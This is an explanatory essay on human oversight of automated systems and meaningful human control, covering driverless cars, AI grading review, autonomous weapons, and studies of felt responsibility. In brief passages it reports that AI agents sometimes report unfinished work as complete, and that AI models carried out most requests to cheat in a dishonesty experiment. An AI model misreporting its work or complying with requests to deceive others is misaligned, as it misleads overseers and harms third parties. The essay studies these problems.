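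If a change is badly timed, operators may not know who has control, or may wait for the system to act when it has just handed the task back. Johnson found the weakest and least consistent benefits when a drop in the person's performance triggered the change, which some people experienced as a reprimand. Workload and fatigue might be better triggers. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, each point above a person's average workload, on a ten-point scale, cut the odds of catching a missed conflict by about 43%. But the students rated their workload every three minutes, which few workplaces would accept, and the experiment did not reproduce several results from the team's earlier study.

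Handing work to a person who is already overloaded would make matters worse, so a system should hand tasks back during a quiet period, before anything has failed.

### When oversight is the whole job

Some people's only job now is to check an AI system's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

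Most participants started by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. They preferred to concentrate on cases where a mistake was likely or would do the most harm, such as students who had only just failed. One participant who set out to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the rest.

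The participants then designed their own screens. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it drew people back into grading. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence or added reminders to take a break. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job satisfaction to draw up 12 points for designers to consider, including varied work, a clear role, some choice of method, and contact with colleagues and the people affected.

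These suggestions are sensible, but nobody measured whether the new screens helped people catch more errors. Some of the suggestions could do harm. A few participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, and a list sorted by confidence will hide any error with a high confidence score. As with a ranked list of robotaxis, overseers should also check a random sample.

Evidence on shift length is mixed. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes of other work or rest. That fits Mackworth's wartime experiments, in which detection fell within the first half-hour. But when Daniela Buser and colleagues tested professional screeners for an hour in 2020, detection did not decline, with or without breaks, though breaks made the work less distressing. The rule takes up to a third of a screener's viewing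 time, and its value may lie more in keeping people willing to do the job than in improving detection. A one-hour test also can't measure the effects of doing the work for months.

### Designs that need no rescue

All these measures assume that a person can still change the outcome. Where that is doubtful, it is better to design the system so that nobody has to step in. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee many interacting AI agents in real time, and suggest that such systems may need limits built in before use.

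The simplest such design is a safe stop. Trains have long had a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when the driver releases it, so the train stops if the driver collapses. A driverless car can pull over when its software reaches its limits. But stopping has to be safe in the circumstances. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software had misjudged the collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. During the San Francisco power cut, stationary driverless cars delayed an ambulance.

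A company can also limit where and when a system operates. Engineers call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. A shuttle that runs only on a fenced route in daylight will never need help with a motorway junction at night. These limits make the service less useful, and they work only if the system can detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, for example when fog arrives in the middle of a journey.

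Making software's actions reversible gives a distant operator more time to step in. An AI agent can work on a copy of a database, and a delete command can move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. An operator who finds a mistake the next morning can still repair it. Copies take up storage and time, and some actions, such as sending an email or paying a stranger, cannot be reliably undone.

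Those actions can wait. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay helps only if somebody uses it, so it has to satisfy

delay > time until someone looks + time to decide + time to cancel

If a reviewer checks the queue at nine each morning, an action that enters it at five past nine waits almost 24 hours for review. With a 12-hour delay, it would take effect before anyone saw it. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, which is a good reason to delay only actions that are both risky and irreversible.

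The system also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't answer. *Coactive Design* describes an earlier robot that sent its operator questions such as "Can I drive through?" and made the decision itself if no reply came in time. That suits a robot crossing an empty field, but near people it is usually safer for the robot to wait.

A human backup adds safety when failures develop slowly or are obvious, the person has evidence that the system lacks, and their action can still help. Without these conditions, a backup may only appear to add safety. It can even reduce safety if a company removes an automatic protection because a person is present. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled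 the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had programmed that software to delay hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for even an attentive person to respond.

### Checking a remote assistance desk

In an operation like Waymo's, remote agents answer questions from robotaxis. If, for example, the fleet sends 30 questions a day about school buses and 210 agents share them across all shifts, each agent gets one about once a week. The table compares this task with an emergency that the public might expect the same agent to handle.

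| Question | A stationary car asks about a school bus | A moving car has not detected a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent see? | Video of the bus, but not what happened before | Nothing, because the car has sent no request |
| How long do they have? | Until the bus leaves | A few seconds at most |
| How often do they practise? | About once a week | Never at work |
| Can their action change the outcome? | Yes, for better or worse | No |

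In the second case, the agent can't protect the pedestrian, even if an alarm reaches the desk. People in the driving experiments needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the other cars in a scene were, and a car at 30 mph travels 94 to 161 metres in that time. The car has to detect the pedestrian and brake by itself, and the company shouldn't count the agent as a safeguard.

In the first case the agent can help, but lack of practice and misinterpretation can lead to mistakes. The company could mix five recorded bus scenes with known answers into each shift, without sending the replies to any car. An agent working five shifts a week would then judge about 26 scenes instead of one, and the company would learn how often its agents are wrong. It could also split the Austin car's prompt into two questions, one about the vehicle and one about its lights.

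Finally, the car could stay where it is unless two agents independently agree that it may go. This adds almost no delay when the bus is loading children, because the traffic behind has to stop too, but if the bus is parked with its lights off, the car holds up traffic until the second agent replies.

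## What makes control from a distance meaningful?

A remote agent with enough time, information and practice can prevent some harms. When a harm happens anyway, it may be unclear whether the agent, the company or anyone else is morally responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

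### The responsibility gap

Matthias was concerned with machines that go on learning after people start to use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
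3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that the usual ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

Unpredictable behaviour in an automated system is not enough to show that no one is responsible for it. A hospital may not know which scan a self-adjusting diagnostic program will misread, but it does know that such a program can get worse, and it can test the program every month. If it never tests the program, it is responsible for taking that risk. Responsibility is harder to assign when a hospital tests carefully and still harms a patient.

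Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could answer for it:

1. Fighting a war is permissible only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it made choices they could not predict.
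3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon chose its own targets and the orders did not determine which.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. That leaves nobody, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

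Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2023 that there is no responsibility gap. If someone took an unreasonable risk in building or using a machine that caused harm, that person is to blame. If nobody did, the harm was a blameless accident, of the kind that happens with every technology. They think people should worry instead about "control gaps", where nobody has reduced a machine's risks to an acceptable level.

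Daniel Tigard also denied the gap, in 2021, partly because responsibility takes several forms. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains these forms using Herbert, a fictional executive whose company finds him responsible for rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity. Herbert is *accountable* if he deserves blame, and *answerable* if he has to explain the decision. The decision is *attributable* to him if it reflects his own values. A company could therefore owe a victim an explanation even if it would be unfair to blame any of its staff.

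Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but consider them tolerable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that societies already tolerate a certain rate of failure in engineered products, and could also tolerate it in weapons that put civilians at no greater risk than human soldiers do. John Danaher suggested in 2022 that some gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the guilt of making it.

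Sparrow's first premise is hard to defend in full. A defective shell can kill civilians without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that all artillery is wrong. But his worry is reasonable, since a commander who can always blame the machine has less reason to be careful. Even when somebody is at fault, it may be impossible to show who it was if the system has dozens of contributors and poor records. Both problems are easier to prevent during design.

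### From weapons to a general theory

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes the group's principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases such as an operator pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

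The phrase "meaningful human control" left open how close the control had to be. Some writers thought careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures was enough, while others insisted that an operator must decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought nobody could settle this without a theory of control, and they adapted one from the debate about free will.

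John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for what they do if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a neighbour but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person acts through a process that someone else put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

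The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This depends on what the system would do if things were different, as well as on what it has done so far. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children near the target. A weapon that tracks this reason would detect children and hold its fire if they were there, and would not report them if they weren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which worked only because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow.

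The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules. That supervisor can't be the person who satisfies the condition.

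Tracing can lead back to an earlier moment. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Tracing can also lead to other people. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

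Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system while it works. A car that slows down near schools because lawmakers want children to be safe tracks the lawmakers' reasons, even though none of them is near it. By contrast, when the operator presses the button by reflex, the attack depends on that press but doesn't respond to anything the operator thinks.

### From "brake now" to "get home safely"

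Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered the reasons a system might track from near to far. A near reason concerns one action at one moment, such as braking now. A far reason is broader and covers a longer period, such as a plan to get home safely or a society's traffic norms. A car can respond perfectly to near reasons and still fail to track far ones. It might brake, merge and give way when it should, but choose a fast and dangerous road when the passenger would rather arrive late than take risks.

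The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg shows how the two conditions apply. The NTSB found that the car's software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, as Herzberg was doing. The table lists some of the reasons relevant that night, from near to far.

| Reason | Whose reason | Did the car respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for the person ahead | Any attentive driver's | No |
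| Avoid braking hard for false alarms | Uber's engineers' | Yes, by delaying hard braking for a second |
| Finish the test drive without hurting anyone | Uber's and the operator's | No |
| Protect pedestrians wherever they cross | Society's | No |

The car tracked one reason well, but at the expense of more important ones, so it failed the tracking condition.

Whether the car met the tracing condition is less clear. Kozlovski argues that naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person is not enough. That person also needs suitable training and a realistic chance to act. The operator knew the job included watching the road but was looking at a phone, and the car's alert came too late to help. An operator in that position can become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The people at Uber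 who decided to turn off Volvo's emergency braking were better placed to understand what the car could do without it. If one of them also accepted responsibility for relying on a single bored operator, the car met the tracing condition even though it failed the tracking condition.

To meet both conditions, Uber could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on and designed the software to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road. It could also have appointed a manager who understood the test results and had the authority to take the cars off the road.

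### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the individual overseer instead of the whole system. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
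| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The overseer doesn't know what state the system is in |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist overseer of university admissions overrides high rankings for people of colour |

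On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, but also needs fitting intentions to be an effective overseer. The racist overseer is fully responsible for the result but, lacking fitting intentions, is useless as a safeguard.

If the job is too dull for anyone to stay alert, the overseer lacks self-control and so is not responsible for missing the danger. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several people to be responsible for the same risk, but it doesn't by itself identify who is responsible in this case. Tracing does, by leading back to whoever designed the job. The definition is more useful than tracking and tracing to an employer who wants to know whether a particular person can do the work, because tracking and tracing could both hold in a system that nobody is watching.

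Sterz and colleagues also point out that a measure meant to make overseers more responsible can backfire. If overseers have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let a bad output through because they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

### Attempts to measure control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used a driving simulator in the Netherlands. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each automated run, it steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In half of these runs, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel the whole time. In the other half, the automation let go when the driver applied enough force. After each run, drivers rated how much they felt in control,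 responsible and understood by the car.

Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering, and they came less close to a collision. Their ratings were much harder to predict from their driving. George and colleagues expected 15 links between driving and ratings and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt understood. This link would still be statistically significant after correcting for 15 tests. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control, but that link would not be significant after the same correction.

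The car was following a recorded path and could not respond to the driver's intentions. Drivers who felt that it understood them were mistaken, so a smooth steering wheel can make people feel that a car is tracking their intentions when it is not. The experiment therefore measured people's feeling of control, which may be a poor guide to how much control they have. George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method, not as general findings about drivers.

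In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 interviews with people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for remarks about safety or trust during particular manoeuvres, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

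| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. But in about a quarter of the remarks about feeling safe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over, and one almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others assumed that the car drove better than they did.

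The strong pattern in the table is partly built into the data, because a driver who complains that the car brakes too late is reporting both the failure and the fear. Suryana and colleagues also looked only at the driver's own reasons, which were mostly near ones. A car that speeds because its driver likes speeding would count as tracking, regardless of what a cyclist beside it wants.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) arranges the influences on control by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, trainers and the immediate surroundings, and then by governments, regulators and society. Each can improve control in a different way: a driver learns from experience, a manufacturer sends a software update, and a regulator changes the rules. Calvert also adds backup safeguards,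 which the original theory left out.

This framework produces no score, but Calvert describes an earlier model that does. It rates how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise meaningful control. Such a score could help compare two designs, but it is only as reliable as the judgments used to produce it, such as how highly to rate a driver's understanding. The newer framework seems most useful for finding people designers have overlooked. For example, Calvert notes that one framework for autonomous weapons includes the operator but nobody else who influences the weapon.

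### Setting an AI agent's terms in advance

Far reasons matter especially for AI agents, which take many small steps that may each look sensible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. It declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision. The research leader would never have agreed to that, but no single refusal would have alerted her.

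If she approved every message, she would gain nothing from having the agent, and monthly statistics might come too late for the students. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, covering four things:

- what the agent should achieve, and which aims come first
- what it may and may not do
- which values and duties it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
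- when it must hand a decision back to her

She then reads what the agent did and revises the agenda, perhaps by putting students ahead of journalists. Intervention during the work is still useful, but the agenda determines when the agent has to ask for it.

Baum and colleagues also use this arrangement to address the responsibility gap. If the agenda left out something it should have covered, or she never checked the results, she is at fault. If the agenda was adequate but the software could not represent it or the agent ignored it, the provider has to answer for the failure. If everyone did their part and a confidential draft still leaked in a way nobody could have foreseen, she is not to blame but remains answerable, which means the people affected are entitled to an explanation from her.

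David Shoemaker's work on responsibility suggests an objection. He holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and she had none at the moment of the leak. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. This is a convincing reason to expect an explanation from her. It would not satisfy someone who agrees with Sparrow that someone must deserve punishment for a wrongful death, because in the blameless case no one does.

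The proposal also depends on people reading accurate records of what their agents did. But few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or checked logs, and agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete. Baum and colleagues accept that people should wait to deploy a high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they leave cases with several supervisors, or with agents that negotiate with each other, for later work.

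### Vague terms, paper compliance and competing reasons

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics call meaningful human control ill-defined. Kozlovski asks, for example, whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner workings as an expert would. He notes that the theory leaves this open deliberately, so that it can fit different settings. Sterz and colleagues defend their own conditions in the same way. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking.

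This is a good defence of a general definition, but a law or contract that uses the term without further detail leaves each company to decide what it means. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the definition more specific with two recommendations that an employer could check. Designers should define the situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can, and nobody should have more responsibility than their ability and authority allow.

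An organisation can also meet the conditions on paper by writing an agenda, holding regular reviews and naming a responsible manager, without changing anything the system does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their approach can't prevent it, though they think it makes the pretence easier to spot. An inspector can test the tracking condition, because it concerns what would happen if the reasons changed. The inspector could add a rule against sharing unpublished work, send the agent a friendly request for a manuscript and see what it does. To check tracing, the inspector could ask the named manager how the system behaves in unusual conditions and whether they could stop it today.

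Deciding whose reasons should count is harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track the reasons that really count for or against an action, whatever its user wants. But some of those reasons apply to everyone, so tracking them would not show whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues answer that people have particular duties because of their roles. The research leader, for example, has a duty to her students that a stranger doesn't have. This answer works well for her email, but pedestrians have no role in running the cars that pass them, so someone else has to represent their interests.

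Kozlovski adds that there may be no single action that the reasons favor most. Two job applicants may be good in such different ways that neither is better overall, yet a hiring program will still rank one above the other. Nobody's reasons explain that choice, and the rejected applicant can't get a satisfying answer. An employer could reduce the problem by having the program report such cases as undecided, then letting a person choose or drawing lots.

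### Control or judgement?

Governments also disagree about how close human control of weapons should be. The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". A Department of Defense directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack.

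The US government explained its preference in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks. It argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. It also argued that a missile that guides itself may carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than one that a person steers, and that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

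Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept much of this, since their theory doesn't require direct control either. But they would also require evidence that the weapon responds to the relevant moral reasons, and a person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. The word "appropriate" specifies neither, and it leaves each military to set its own standard. Supporters of "control" prefer it partly because "judgment" sounds more passive. Drafts at the 2025 UN talks combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

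Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an alliance of campaign groups. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that states agreed a text in September 2026 and left the question of a treaty to a conference in November. It also quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group, which listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

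The November conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Its final session ran all night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. More than 100 states had wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations.

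The talks will continue until 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those earlier treaties.

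## Does distance change how responsible people feel and whom others blame?

Philosophers and diplomats argue about who ought to be responsible for what an automated system does, while psychologists have tested how responsible operators feel and whom other people blame. An operator who feels no responsibility for an outcome has less reason to check it, and a company has less reason to fix its system if the public will blame the operator anyway.

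### The feeling of causing an outcome

A person who flips a switch and sees a lamp come on usually feels that they turned it on. Psychologists call this feeling the *sense of agency*. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) describes it as important in assigning moral and legal responsibility. But the feeling can be mistaken, as when someone presses a "close door" button that isn't connected to anything and believes they closed the door.

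Researchers measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt, or by asking them to estimate the short delay between an action and its effect. People judge the same delay to be shorter when they chose the action than when the movement was involuntary, which is called *intentional binding*. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. The participants supervised a simulated flight that had to change course whenever another aircraft appeared in its path. The computer always detected the conflict, but how much of the remaining work it did varied.

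| Condition | Chose the new heading | Entered it | Pressed the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Computer decides | Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer decides and enters | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. The more the computer had done, the longer people thought the delay was, and the less they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. At the shortest delay, the time estimates did not differ reliably.

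The comparison with full automation is imperfect, because people there pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound. The other three conditions all ended with the same button press, so they give better evidence that choosing an action adds to the feeling of causing it. An operator who only clicks "approve" may therefore feel less strongly that they caused the result. But thirteen people is a very small sample, and the time measure is disputed. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people also perceive the gap as shorter when they watch a machine press the key, so the estimates may partly reflect beliefs about cause and effect.

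Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested whether a weaker sense of agency changes what people do. Students inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a little money with each pump, but lost it all if the balloon burst before they stopped. In the first experiment, among balloons that didn't burst, they stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped for them.

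In the second experiment, the computer always did the pumping, and the students had varying freedom over how it started. They rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 when they had complete freedom and 3.8 when they had none. They took slightly less risk when the computer started the pumping by itself than when they pressed a key it had chosen, stopping after 20.5 pumps instead of 21.7. Chen and Zhang concluded that the sense of agency fully explained the effect of automation on risk. But students rated their control after each balloon, so a good result may have made them feel more in control.

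In the third experiment, a warning appeared for 20%, 50% or 80% of the balloons. Students felt more in control and pumped further when warnings were more frequent. This may have nothing to do with agency, because the warning came when the balloon was about half full, so anyone who kept count could tell roughly when it would burst. Chen and Zhang note that an earlier study found a stronger sense of agency with a less reliable system, though that study varied false alarms and theirs varied missed warnings.

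These results don't establish that automation makes people careful in general, because the students were risking only their own small winnings, and people may treat a risk to others quite differently.

### One option or several

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. It also reports that people felt less agency when someone ordered them to act, and that those giving the orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves.

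Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether the number of options also affects felt responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available for some people and greyed out unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

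People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. They also felt the least knowledgeable and the least as though they had caused the crash. People with one option didn't rate the AI system's developer as more or less responsible than the other groups did. The paper's abstract reports no change in the rated responsibility of the AI system itself, but its results section reports a significant change.

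Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Yet nobody could have prevented the crash in their last video, and people with two or more options still felt more responsible for it. This suggests that an employer could make operators feel more responsible by giving them two buttons, neither of which helps. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and hold that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

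Past mistakes may also explain part of the difference. In the first nine videos, people with one option made better decisions than the rest because that option was always right. The others had probably crashed more drones through their own errors, so they would have had good reason to feel responsible. Removing options improved accuracy only when a single option was left. At that point the person could contribute almost nothing except a refusal, and people refused in fewer than 2% of all decisions.

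### Asking a machine to cheat

A weaker feeling of responsibility could make it easier to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. People saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

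Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported the rolls | 95% |
| Program, with an exact rule for each number | About 75% |
| Program, trained on a set of examples the person chose | About 50% |
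| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. A person can turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine, but writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes the intention hard to deny.

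The 15% somewhat exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. The main findings held, however, when the researchers compared the totals that people's instructions produced, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% with exact rules, and vagueness can't explain it. Perhaps writing a rule for a machine felt less like lying than reporting a false number.

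People who delegated a task did not clearly ask for more dishonesty from a machine than from a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between instructions for a human and for an AI model. In a game about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

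The larger difference was in how often agents complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the AI rates may be out of date, but the findings about what people ask for don't depend on the model.

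The most effective safeguard was a plain prohibition against misreporting the rolls under any circumstances, added to the end of the user's instructions. This supports the part of Baum and colleagues' proposal that has people write down what an agent may not do. A written limit protects others from the agent and makes it harder for the person to claim afterwards that they never meant the agent to cheat.

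### Does being far away make harm easier?

Many people believe that it is easier to hurt someone from a distance. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. He told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reanalysed 21 versions of the experiment.

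| Situation | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, no cries | 26 |
| Victim in the next room, audible cries | 25 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 |
| Volunteer reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number to call | 9 |

The first four rows support the common belief, although hearing the victim through a wall made almost no difference. The last two complicate it. Obedience rose when someone else gave the shocks, by about as much as it fell when the victim was moved from the next room to arm's length. Volunteers were also much less likely to continue once the experimenter had gone, so distance from the experimenter reduced obedience while distance from the victim increased it. A drone operator may be thousands of miles from the target and a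 few feet from a commander, and in Milgram's laboratory both the distance from one and the closeness to the other would have made obedience more likely.

The numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests. Tomasz Grzyb, a psychologist who helped plan a new test, points out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram compared separate experiments run at different times, and that the ones about distance used only men. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often departed from the script and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. A volunteer might doubt the shocks more easily when the victim was behind a wall than when the victim's hand was on the shock plate, and might obey for that reason.

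Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, applied the idea to military software. She argued that a computer interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions, and that the problem gets worse if they treat the interface as a legitimate authority. On this view, a screen that recommends a strike can both separate the operator from the target, as the wall did, and serve as an authority, as the experimenter did. The paper makes an argument about design and does not report an experiment showing that operators behave this way.

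Many drone crews work in a different country from their targets, but their cameras can show them a person's daily routine for days before a strike and the bodies afterwards, which fast-jet pilots seldom see. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, in which 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10% to 18% they cited for troops returning from deployment, but much higher than the rate of under 1% in drone operators' medical records. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and number of deployments.

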